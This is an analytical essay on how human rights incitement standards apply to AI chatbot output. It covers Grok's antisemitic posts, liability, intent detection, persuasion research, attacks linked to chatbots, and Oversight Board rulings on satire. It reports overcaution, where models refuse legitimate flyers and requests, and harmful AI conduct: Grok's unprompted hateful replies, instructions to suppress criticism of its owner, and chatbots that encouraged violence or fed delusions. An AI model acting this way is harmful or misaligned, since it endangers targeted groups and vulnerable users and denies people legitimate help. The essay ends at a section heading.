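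On 9 July, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. A German lawmaker, Ralf Stegner, called for sanctions (Bloomberg Law, *Europe’s Clash With Musk’s xAI Escalates on Grok’s Rants*, 2025). A Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission took the matter "extremely seriously" (The Times of Israel). The Commission then summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting on 15 July (Swindle, *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*, 2025).

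Some of the complaints concerned other posts. Malay Mail (2025) reports that Grok also made offensive comments about Polish politicians, and that a Turkish court blocked some of its content after the authorities complained of insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values. Article 20(2) does not cover insults to politicians. If a party leader had published the antisemitic posts, however, a prosecutor could have pointed to very direct content, a public medium and a clear target group. The prosecutor would still have had to prove that violence or discrimination was reasonably likely, but could have inferred the leader's intent fairly easily.

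### Treating the user as the speaker

One answer is that the user is the speaker and the model is a tool. This works well for the leaflet, because the man chose the target, the audience and the purpose, and it hardly matters that a program improved his wording. If he distributes the leaflet, he is inciting his neighbours just as if he had written every word. Whether a draft that only he has read could already do harm falls under the Rabat factors of extent and likelihood.

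Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, takes a similar view of liability. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025), he argues that prompts influence the output so heavily that it is hard to see how an engineer "upstream" could be liable for it. He may be right about who should be liable, but that doesn't mean the model should write the leaflet. A printer who reads the order and sees its purpose has a good reason to refuse it, even though the customer is the one inciting violence.

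Treating the user as the speaker is only partly convincing for the Grok posts. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and the person who asked about a 20th-century figure may well have wanted it to name Hitler. But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. Two months earlier, Grok had answered questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, and the people who asked those questions cannot reasonably be called the speakers.

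Companies benefit if the user's intent is what counts. When Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, SpaceX's AI subsidiary blamed "bad actors" who had misused the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The defence is stronger in this dispute because users had asked for such images. Virginia replies that the company deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users. The company may therefore have made a bad decision even if users also had bad intent.

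### Treating the company as the speaker

Gawkowski held the company responsible for the Grok posts. In his letter to the Commission, he argued that the harm had arisen "by design" and pointed to the instruction about politically incorrect claims. On this view, a model's text expresses the choices its developer made in training and its deployer made in the system prompt.

How true this is depends on how specific the instructions are. Atkinson and colleagues argue that nobody is speaking when a model generates text, but they exempt output that someone has specifically directed, though an insignificant filter does not count as direction. The distinction is useful here too, and three Grok incidents from 2025 illustrate it.

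In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, xAI attributed Grok's remarks about South Africa to an unauthorised change directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In both incidents, a person had decided what Grok should say or leave out. The July instructions that xAI published were mostly about tone. They told Grok to be blunt and to match the mood of a thread, which is different from telling it to praise Hitler.

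On the public evidence, xAI was careless in July, or at most reckless, and neither is enough under the Rabat Plan. To show intent, Gawkowski would need evidence that someone at xAI wanted antisemitic posts. In the incidents where someone did choose the message, xAI attributed the change to an individual employee or an unauthorised edit, so that person's intent was not necessarily the company's.

The case for treating the developer as the speaker is even weaker with the leaflet, because the developer neither knew about the Roma families nor wanted anyone to attack them. A deployer, however, could intend incitement. If a political group built a chatbot and instructed it to end every answer with a call to drive Roma people out of town, the group would be inciting hatred through the chatbot, whatever the exact wording of the output.

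Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics consultancy, argues in the Index on Censorship article that developers should take responsibility because they design and build chatbots and choose the training data. The article also describes a 2024 ruling against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but had to compensate him because the airline was responsible for the information on its website. These are good arguments for making a company pay for damage or correct a fault. But the crime of incitement depends on intent, and Air Canada was liable whether or not it meant to mislead the passenger.

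### If there is no speaker

Perhaps nobody was speaking when Grok praised Hitler. If so, the lack of intent that some American scholars cite to argue that AI output is unprotected would also mean that there was no advocacy, and Article 20(2) would not apply.

This makes little difference for the leaflet, because even though the model's draft would have no speaker, the man would supply the intent when he handed out copies. The gap matters when text reaches an audience without a person deciding to publish it, as Grok's public replies did.

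A state could still act under Article 19(3), and a narrow order to take down posts recommending camps for Jews would have a good chance of passing the three-part test. But Article 20 would not require the state to prohibit the posts, so a government that sympathised with them could leave them online without breaching it.

The opposite danger is that a government that no longer has to identify an inciter may find it easier to restrict anything a machine writes. Gawkowski told a radio station that "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". He is right that AI has no freedom of speech, but its users have a right to receive information. The grounds for the Turkish order included insults to a head of state, for which the Human Rights Committee would expect much more justification.

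*The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes a paradox in American law, where text that a machine produces without intent or accountability might receive the strongest protection for speech. The difficulty is smaller under the Covenant, which does not require anyone to protect hateful output, but the strongest international rule against such output does not clearly apply either. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, told Index on Censorship that even a company with free-expression rights could not rely on them to express hate speech in Europe. Even without that protection, it remains unclear whether anyone has committed incitement.

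### Using purpose and knowledge instead

The remaining answer is to replace intent with things other people can observe. For a request, this could be the purpose evident from its wording and the surrounding conversation. For output that nobody requested, it could be what the company knew about the risk and did about it.

Inferring intent from a request is similar to the Rabat Plan's approach, since courts also have to infer intent and the Plan treats context as evidence of it. A man who asks for a leaflet and specifies the street, the night and the effect he wants has given strong evidence of his purpose. A developer can therefore refuse to produce the leaflet without deciding who its legal author would be.

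xAI is better criticised for what it knew than for an alleged plan to spread antisemitism. After the May incident, the company had promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, so it knew that a faulty instruction could distort Grok's public answers. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. According to xAI's own timeline, its staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, but the 16 hours that began at 11 p.m. the night before ended at about 3 p.m. Grok therefore stayed online for roughly three hours or more after they had noticed.

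Leaving Grok running was at most reckless, so a knowledge standard is looser than the Rabat test. It suits duties to prevent harm, such as those the DSA already imposes, better than it suits criminal law. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. The Commission can establish a breach without showing that anyone at X wanted the harm. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions sexually explicit images but not the antisemitic posts. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules.

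### The cost of dropping intent

Requiring intent makes the crime of incitement harder to prove, which protects people who handle hateful material for other reasons. If a developer drops the requirement and considers only whether a text could stir up hatred, its model may refuse a historian who wants a 1930s leaflet translated, or a moderator who needs examples of anti-Roma slogans to train new staff. If the developer requires intent in every case, its rules will not cover Grok's posts, because probably nobody meant them to incite anyone.

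A developer can avoid much of this dilemma by treating requested and unrequested output differently. When it deletes an antisemitic post that nobody asked for, it silences no one, and readers seem to lose no useful information. The developer can therefore judge such output by its content, reach and likely effect, without looking for intent. When someone asks for a text, a refusal may deprive them of help with their own expression, so their purpose should still matter.

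In many cases, the output combines what the user requested with what the model added. The user who asked Grok for a historical figure had not asked it to recommend camps. It seems fair to hold users responsible for what they requested, including what they plainly hinted at, and the company responsible for what the system added. A state that wants to punish the company for those additions should still have to prove much more than that they appeared in the output.

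### Can models recognise a user's purpose?

This approach depends on models being able to tell a historian's request from an agitator's. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests. Each set presented the same task with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. A good model would help fully with the harmless version, give limited help with the ambiguous one, and refuse or redirect the malicious one.

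The models often failed to adjust in this way. Ambiguous requests caused many of the failures, and small changes in wording could change an answer from safe to unsafe. General answers were not reliably safer, because they could still reveal something useful for causing harm. Models did much better when they turned an ambiguous request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it.

Hate and harassment was among the areas where models most consistently gave safe answers to all three versions, but a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score on that measure. The category also covers bullying and humiliating individuals, so it does not directly test incitement against groups. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers, and both were also among the models they tested. This makes the ranking of models less reliable than the general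 finding that models struggle with ambiguity.

People find ambiguous requests difficult too. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to infer the user's purpose from the request alone and decide whether the request was harmful. Their agreement on harmfulness was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers deliberately chose 1,275 difficult requests, many of them disguised, so people would presumably agree more often about everyday ones.

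Ferrao and colleagues also compared written descriptions of what the user wanted. The annotators' descriptions had an average similarity of 0.62 to one another, while those from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.50 against the human ones. Larger models may do better. Safety classifiers trained on the human descriptions had the best average results of all the systems the researchers tested on five other benchmarks. Such training can help a classifier interpret a request more accurately, but not recover a purpose that the user has left out or lied about.

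These results support refusing when a malicious purpose is evident, but they are a poor basis for refusing on suspicion alone. If someone writes only "make this leaflet about the Roma camp more persuasive", the model could offer to strengthen a complaint about rubbish collection, say openly that it will not attack the residents as a group, and ask what the leaflet is for. The user may lie about the purpose, but a council officer with a real rubbish problem would still get help with the leaflet.

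## How likely is harm when only one person sees the output?

Someone can plainly want to incite violence but have no realistic chance of succeeding. Under the Rabat Plan, courts should therefore also consider the context of a statement, its extent and the likelihood of harm. A court can usually establish all three for a speech in a market square. But a private chat has no crowd, and the developer often does not know where the user is or what they will do next.

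### Three factors written for public speech

The context factor depends on the time and place of the speech, which a court can examine afterwards. When the Oversight Board judged the posts from the 2024 riots, it knew where violence had broken out and which rumours were circulating. Unless it can search the news, a model asked for an angry speech about asylum seekers may have no information about a mob attacking a hotel in the user's town the night before, because its training data end at an earlier date.

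The model may have a lot of information about the user, though. The Council of Europe notes that many products have memory features, which retain details from past conversations and reveal a user's identity and preferences. But a developer may hold a year of someone's private messages without knowing anything about the street they live on.

OHCHR's text of the Plan illustrates the extent factor by contrasting a single leaflet with a broadcast, and a restricted environment with one open to everyone. A chatbot's answer goes only to the person who asked for it, so it reaches fewer people than even a leaflet. The Camden Principles' requirement of an intention to promote hatred publicly also weighs against treating a private answer as incitement. If speech must satisfy all six factors to be a crime, as the United Nations tells its field offices, an answer that never leaves the chat will rarely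 qualify.

The likelihood factor requires a reasonable probability of action and a fairly direct causal link. It includes imminence, but the Plan does not say how soon the harm must come. The omission hardly matters when someone shouts an order to a crowd outside a mosque. But if a man asks a chatbot for a leaflet, he still has to print it and hand it out, and some of his neighbours have to read it and decide to attack. Each step depends on someone's choice, and months may pass between steps.

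### The case for a higher threshold

These differences are a good reason for developers to allow more in a private chat than a platform allows in public. Text that nobody else reads cannot stir up a crowd or humiliate the people it describes. The user may decide not to publish it, and if they do, a platform or the police can still respond.

People also use private conversations to work out what they think. Someone who has just been burgled might type an ugly generalisation about the family next door and ask whether it is true. A model that answers with accurate crime figures will probably do more good than one that ends the conversation.

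This argument is much weaker for practical instructions, because one reader is enough to use them. McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, discusses *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry followed at least 20 of its instructions when he murdered three people in 1993. When a user asks for instructions like these, the size of the audience hardly matters, and the developer should consider how much the answer would add to what the user can already do.

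False claims are also harder to correct when they are made in private. The Council of Europe warns that generative AI could leave each user an "audience of one", receiving tailored content in isolation. It is concerned about losing shared public debate, not about incitement, but the same isolation complicates the Rabat factor of extent, under which a small audience suggests less risk. Several commenters on the Haifa video pointed out that it was fake. But if a chatbot tells a man that his Muslim neighbours are planning an attack, no neighbour, journalist or moderator will see the claim to correct it.

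### When an answer reaches more people

A user can publish what the chatbot wrote without the developer knowing, but the request often suggests whether they plan to. Someone who asks for a slogan that fits on a placard, or for forty versions of a post for forty accounts, is evidently writing for other people. The developer can then consider the likely audience along with the user's apparent purpose.

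A model can also give similar answers to very many people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, estimate that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week. If a model has learned to mention Roma people whenever someone asks about pickpockets, its private answers could together reach more readers than a national newspaper.

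The developer should therefore measure extent differently depending on where the content came from. If the model tends to give a certain kind of answer, the relevant audience is everyone likely to receive it. If one user requested a draft, the relevant audience is everyone that user could plausibly reach.

Some AI systems publish their own output or send it to many people. Grok's replies on X were public from the start, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold conversations with voters. An AI agent could write to thousands of people in an afternoon. Each message might have only one reader, but whoever runs the agent is conducting a public campaign and usually knows its targets and timing. The case for a higher threshold does not apply to these systems.

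### Can a conversation make up for its small audience?

If a private conversation is unusually persuasive, it might be more dangerous than one would expect from the size of its audience. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, tested AI persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They first published the results in June 2026 and have since revised the paper.

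In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

The AI models changed people's views more than every group of human persuaders did:

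- by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers;
- by 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament;
- by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions;
- by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

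Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This suggests that a model that produces many invented crime statistics could spread prejudice effectively, though the researchers did not test this.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

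Most of these effects faded. In a September 2026 follow-up, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

The experiments are weak evidence about violence. Giving away part of a small bonus is easy and socially approved, whereas someone who attacks a neighbour has to overcome fear and conscience and risk prison. The participants had agreed to take part in paid conversations, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade them. The researchers also did not compare a conversation with a public post, so the results do not show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a post with the same message. A developer can reasonably cite the study to show that a chatbot can change one reader's mind, but not to show a reasonable probability that the reader will attack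 anyone.

### Attackers who used chatbots

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "that's very wise", according to The Journal (2023). Three days before his arrest, it reassured him that he could go after his target earlier than planned.

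The *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) give a more complicated account of the chatbot's influence. One psychiatrist thought Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal state made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and another thought the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions. But Chail conceived the plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

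The chatbot also contributed to Chail's decision to stop. He told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered it telling him that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. Hilliard also found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence but still bore significant responsibility, and sentenced him to nine years' custody, starting in hospital.

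The chatbot did not give Chail the idea for the attack, but it may have strengthened his resolve, and it apparently helped to end the attack. A prosecutor would struggle to describe that as direct causation. The court did not have to decide whether the chatbot had incited him, and Article 20(2) would not cover encouragement to kill a monarch unless it also advocated hatred of a national, racial or religious group. Twenty days before his arrest, Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin. Its replies were dangerous even though only he saw them, because he was already armed and planning an attack.

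A later case shows how much information a developer can have about a user. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) examines the chats of Phoenix Ikner, whom prosecutors accuse of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University in April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty. He had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages over the previous year, some of them about loneliness, extremist violence and suicide. On the morning of the shooting, he asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings. He also asked when the student union was busiest, and the attack began about three minutes after his last question.

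*ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage harm. This is a fair point about each answer by itself, since almost anyone can innocently ask when a student union is busy. But the earlier questions in the same user's history made this one alarming. The argument that a system could not have recognised the danger gets weaker as the system has more context.

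Refusing to answer may not be enough in such a case. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI deactivated an 18-year-old's account over discussions of gun violence but did not tell the police, although alarmed employees urged it to. The same person later carried out a massacre at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Closing an account ends the conversation but leaves the user free to carry out a plan. Reporting someone to the police is much more intrusive, however, so it should require stronger evidence that an attack is near.

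Some lawsuits also allege that a chatbot started a plan itself. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a suit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, who later killed himself. They allege that Google's Gemini convinced him that federal agents were watching him, then sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. He went, but no truck appeared. Google says the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play and that its models are not perfect. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which claims that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and wrote a plan to murder him. If these allegations are true, a developer that judged risk by audience size would have missed both dangers.

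### Judging a rule by its effects

Deaths linked to AI use are rare compared with the number of people who use chatbots. McHugh reports that a public database listed 19 between the start of 2025 and July 2026. The database may miss many deaths, and a link does not prove that a chatbot caused the death. Even so, a developer that refused only when a particular answer would probably lead to violence would hardly ever refuse.

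But a developer trains a model to respond in similar ways to similar requests, so it is effectively making a rule rather than deciding on each answer separately. It should therefore judge proportionality by the rule's effect on everyone it applies to or otherwise affects. The Rabat Plan supports this approach for laws, stating that restrictions should not limit speech in a "wide or untargeted way" and that their benefit should outweigh the harm to expression.

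As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model receives 100,000 requests for persuasive text that criticises an ethnic or religious group. Of these, 99,500 are legitimate, such as a complaint about a church's finances or an example for a lesson on propaganda. The other 500 come from people who want to incite hatred, and 200 of those people would publish the result.

The developer considers two rules. Under the broad rule, the model refuses 90% of the malicious requests and 20% of the legitimate ones. Under the narrow rule, it refuses only when the request or conversation shows a harmful purpose, so it refuses 60% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. Under either rule, two-thirds of the would-be publishers it refuses write the text themselves or get it from another model.

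| Invented example, per 100,000 requests | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legitimate requests refused | 19,900 | 995 |
| Harmful publications prevented | 60 | 40 |
| Legitimate refusals per publication prevented | about 332 | about 25 |

The broad rule prevents more harm than the narrow rule, but the developer has to justify the difference between them. Compared with the narrow rule, the broad rule prevents 20 more publications and refuses 18,905 more legitimate requests, or about 945 for each extra publication prevented. If one in every 1,000 such publications led to an attack, the broad rule would prevent one more attack for every five million requests, while refusing about 945,000 more legitimate ones. Hateful publications can also cause discrimination and fear, which this estimate doesn't count, but the broad rule still looks hard to justify on these numbers.

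If riots break out and malicious requests rise from 500 to 5,000 in every 100,000, with the other figures unchanged, the broad rule would refuse about 90 legitimate requests for each extra publication it prevents, instead of 945. Each publication would also be more likely to lead to violence. Tightening the rule temporarily and locally could then be proportionate, even though the developer does not know what any particular user will do.

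The calculation counts every refusal equally, although a refusal does more harm when the user has no good substitute. The developer can estimate wrongful refusals by testing the model, but it is much harder to learn how many refused users publish the text anyway. If nearly all of them do, even the narrow rule prevents little harm.

One objection is that human rights belong to individuals, so a developer should not weigh one person's request against a harm that someone else might cause. The Human Rights Committee does expect a state to identify a specific threat in each case, and the calculation cannot identify one. It can show that a rule is too broad, but it does not justify refusing a historian whose purpose is clearly harmless from the conversation.

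The totals also don't show whose requests the model wrongly refuses. The Council of Europe warns that automated moderation is especially likely to harm expression when it ignores context and differences in language and culture. In the invented example, 300 of the narrow rule's 995 wrongful refusals might be of requests from Roma organisations that quote abuse to report it. The overall error rate would still be 1%, but the rule would be obstructing people it is meant to protect. The developer should therefore check whose requests the model refuses as well as how many.

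## How do fiction, satire and art change the assessment?

A novelist writing a speech for a racist politician and a campaigner who wants to give a racist speech may ask a model for nearly the same words. The Rabat factor most directly relevant to the difference is content and form, which covers directness, style and the balance between the arguments, in the wording that Faith4Rights (2022) reproduces. A scene in which somebody answers the politician is more balanced than a monologue.

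The Plan does not say which forms should count in a speaker's favour, but ARTICLE 19's guidance for courts goes into more detail. Under that guidance, a direct call to act is evidence of advocacy, and describing people as vermin or insects is a hallmark of incitement to violence. Coded language can be as direct as plain language when the audience knows the code, as when "go to work" meant killing during the Rwandan genocide. But courts should take particular care before interfering with art, because many works are meant to provoke strong feelings without inciting anyone. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, found it disproportionate to ban a gallery from ever showing a satirical painting.

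Article 19(2) of the Covenant expressly protects expression "in the form of art", and the Human Rights Committee wants the form of expression considered in judging whether a state's restriction is proportionate. Art can still be restricted under Article 19(3). Two of the cases that ARTICLE 19 collected show how courts can give form too much weight. A Brazilian court dismissed charges over a song about the supposed smell and ugliness of black women because its purpose was to entertain, although a song can entertain one group by degrading another. Poland's Supreme Court held in 2007 that a placard promising to "liberate" the country from Jews was not incitement, partly because the verb was not in the imperative, but a statement can incite people without being phrased as a command.

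### A joke about genocide denial

In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating figure has to choose between two buttons. The figure had a Turkish flag for a face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Facebook removed the meme and eventually explained that the second statement was hate speech.

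In the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision of 2021, a majority read the meme about the Armenian genocide as a whole and ordered Facebook to restore it. People normally use this cartoon to expose a contradiction, and the flag showed that the target was the Turkish government, which denied the genocide while also justifying it. Removing the meme would not help Armenians, since it took their side.

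The minority thought the user might have agreed with the statements. They accepted that satire is often ambiguous, but thought it should be clear whom it is attacking. The majority answered that satire loses some of its effect if people have to declare what they mean.

Facebook had an exception for satire, which it defined as irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity intended to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions. Its public hate speech rules did not include this exception, so users could not easily rely on it. Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content* reports that Facebook agreed to publish it after the decision. Meta's own account of the case, *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide* (2023), still attributes the removal to a ban on hate speech "even in the context of satire", which is hard to reconcile with having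 an exception.

### A fairy tale about rats

The Oversight Board reached the opposite result in its 2022 *Knin cartoon* decision. A Croatian Facebook page had posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* that renamed the town of Hamelin Knin. In it, the rats want a "pure rat country" and persecute the townspeople until a piper lures the rats into a tractor. The rats disappear forever, and everyone lives happily ever after.

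Croatian forces retook the real Knin in 1995 in an operation that reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors. The video never mentions Serbs, and Croatian-speaking moderators reviewed it about 40 times and left it up, apparently because they thought Meta's rule required an explicit comparison between an ethnic group and an animal.

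The Board asked instead what viewers would understand. The comments and 397 user reports showed that people knew the rats represented Serbs. The Board found that the cartoon dehumanised Serbs and celebrated their violent expulsion, and that a metaphor can convey a threat as effectively as a direct statement. In its Rabat analysis, the Board counted the video's form against it because cartoons are especially engaging. It also considered the recent war, the intent to incite ethnic hatred and the video's more than 380,000 views. It required Meta to remove the video although it did not expect imminent harm.

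The Board never discussed whether the cartoon was satire, which is a gap in its reasoning. The video carried the name of a Croatian website that had already featured in public and parliamentary debate about satire and free speech, but the Board mentioned this only as a reason why moderators should have passed the case to specialists. A satire defence would probably have failed anyway, because the cartoon ridicules only the Serbs, whereas the Armenian meme repeats a hateful claim to ridicule the people who make it.

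### Lyrics about a shooting

In January 2022, an Instagram account posted 21 seconds of a music video by the London rapper Chinx (OS). The song was drill, a kind of rap popular among young Black people in the UK. Drill performers describe street violence in the first person and often boast about it. The Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review the song, and Meta removed the clip as a veiled threat that referred to a 2017 shooting.

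Meta's internal guidance required a veiled threat to have both a reference, such as one to past violence, and confirmation from someone with local knowledge that the words could be threatening or lead to violence. In *UK drill music* (2022), the Oversight Board agreed that the lyrics referred to a past shooting. But it also wanted evidence of a present danger, such as earlier lyrics that had led to violence or a complaint from the person supposedly threatened. It found none and ordered Meta to restore the clip. Because bravado is a convention of drill, a drill lyric boasting about a shooting is weaker evidence of a plan than the same words in a private message to a rival.

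Meta had also taken "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, but the experts the Board consulted translated them as "gun" and "shot".

The Board drew on a 2013 report on artistic freedom by the UN Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights. The rapporteur argued that a work of art can have many meanings, that an audience may interpret it differently from the artist, and that "representations of the real must not be confused with the real". On this view, artists should be able to depict crimes without being accused of promoting them. The Board added that art can still be intended to cause harm, and can cause it.

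The Oversight Board distinguished the song from the Knin cartoon, reasoning that the cartoon's hatred was obvious to people in the region, whereas Meta had relied on the police to explain the song. It also noted that nearly 400 users had reported the cartoon and nobody had reported the clip. The number of reports is weak evidence, because the account that posted the clip had fewer than 1,000 followers.

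The police's requests also raised a question of discrimination. According to figures the police corrected in January 2023, all 992 music-related requests they sent to social media and streaming companies in one year concerned drill, and 879 led to removals. Crime is a common subject in many kinds of music, so the lyrics alone don't easily explain this pattern.

### A villain, a ruler and a leaflet

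The Board could examine a finished meme, cartoon or song, whereas a model has only a request. PEN America, which defends writers, suggested in *Speech in the Machine* (2023) that generative AI could lower barriers to expression and give people new outlets for their imagination. A model that will write only pleasant characters offers less of these benefits.

Suppose a novelist asks for a speech in which a politician in an invented 1930s town blames a religious minority for unemployment. The speech has to be both hateful and persuasive, or readers will not believe that the crowd follows him. The model should write it. It can tie the speech to the scene with details such as the politician's vanity, a heckler, and a shopkeeper who stops clapping. It should not add a paragraph explaining that prejudice is wrong unless the novelist wants one, for much the same reason that the majority in the Armenian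 case did not want satirists to have to explain their jokes.

A satirical poem about a living president is an easier case. Exaggeration and insult are normal in satire, and the Human Rights Committee gives particularly strong protection to criticism of public figures. The poem can compare the president to a toad, since it mocks one person who holds power. Comparing an ethnic group to toads would be much more serious, because it would dehumanise people for belonging to the group.

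Suppose a user asks for a story in which a man called Marek reads a leaflet aloud and does nothing else. The leaflet must appear in full, fill a page, name a real street where Roma families live, and tell readers to drive them out on Saturday. This is a request for a leaflet with one sentence of fiction around it, and the model should refuse to write the leaflet. It could instead offer a scene in which Marek reads a few phrases, his hands shake, and his sister recognises the address of a school friend.

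### The frame costs nothing

The obvious objection to any allowance for fiction is that anyone could get around a ban on inciting text by typing "write a story in which" before a request. Users can also claim to be novelists, and a model has no way to check.

The model should consider how the text would work if someone took it out of the story. Someone could print Marek's leaflet unchanged, so the story barely reduces the danger. The model can apply this test without relying on what users say about themselves. The test is also useful for practical instructions, since a working recipe for a nerve agent is just as dangerous when a fictional chemist recites it. A thriller can convince readers that the chemist knows the quantities without stating them.

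However, the test gives poor results if the model uses it alone. On its own, the second button in the Armenian meme is a hateful claim about Armenians, although the meme condemns that claim. The test would also miss the hatred in the Knin cartoon, because the plot conveys it, not any passage that could be cut out.

The model should therefore first assess what the whole work would communicate, as the Board did. That assessment would be enough to refuse a new version of the Knin cartoon. If the whole work is acceptable, the model can then consider what someone would gain by removing the frame. The meme would give them seven words they could have typed themselves, while Marek's story would give them a polished call to action with an address and a date.

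The hardest requests are for convincing speeches about current events. A novelist might want a speech in which a politician attacks Muslims over this year's asylum policy, but someone could post that speech on its own. Refusing everything that could be misused this way would rule out a lot of serious fiction about extremism. It seems better to write the speech as part of a scene, without real addresses, dates or calls to attack anyone, and to check the rest of the conversation for evidence that the user is writing fiction. Three draft chapters are better evidence than a user calling the request a story, though a determined user could fake them too.

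Asking the user about a joke would also address the concerns of both sides in the Armenian case, because the user can tell the model that the meme mocks the Turkish government and still publish it without an explanation.

### Written rules and refusal rates

Article 19's legality condition favours telling users in advance how presenting content as fiction, satire or art changes the assessment. In the drill case, Meta admitted that its rules on violence had no explicit exception for humour, satire or art, and that it leaned towards removal when an artist's work contained threats. The Oversight Board objected that such a presumption could burden marginalised people especially heavily. Meta promised in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence*, to say in its published values that artistic expression is critically important.

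That promise gives a moderator little guidance, and a developer would be no more helpful if it only declared its support for creativity. Any examples it publishes should include pairs, such as the rally speech its model will write and the Marek leaflet it won't. The developer could also borrow a procedure from the Armenian case. After that case, Meta committed to letting users say in an appeal that a policy exception covers their post, as its *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes. In a chat, the model would similarly reconsider a refusal when the user explains the joke or the plot.

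In the Oversight Board's 2026 study, most models refused satirical poems less often than protest flyers about the same leaders and institutions. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused neither, while DeepSeek-R1 refused poems slightly more often than flyers when the target was in a country with permissive speech laws. The Board sensibly counted a poem with no criticism as a refusal, since a user who asks for satire and gets praise has not received what they asked for.

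The models may have refused the flyers because they were for use in protests, since some refusals mentioned the risks of collective action. The results therefore don't show that the models treat satire as a protected form. When the Board asked for satirical poems that depicted or endorsed violence against the authorities, even the model that complied most often, Grok 4 Fast, did so only 35% of the time.

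The study did not include fiction about ethnic or religious groups, so it cannot show whether a model would write a speech for the novelist's politician. A developer could test this by requesting the same hateful speech in a developed scene, in a one-sentence story and with no story at all. If the model refuses all three equally often, the fictional form is not affecting its decisions. If it accepts the one-sentence story but refuses the bare speech, users can get the speech by adding a token story. The developer should also compare genres, such as by requesting a drill verse, a murder ballad and a page of a crime novel about similar shootings. A model that refused mainly the drill verse would be repeating the pattern in the Metropolitan Police's requests.

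## Are blanket refusals on political subjects justified?

Criticism of a government, however harsh, does not fall under Article 20(2), because governments are not national, racial or religious groups. A flyer that attacks a government therefore needs no exception for fiction or satire, yet models still refuse many requests for such flyers. Human rights standards protect political speech more strongly than most other kinds, so they give little support for having a model avoid politics altogether, though a cautious developer might prefer that.

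### Why political speech gets extra protection

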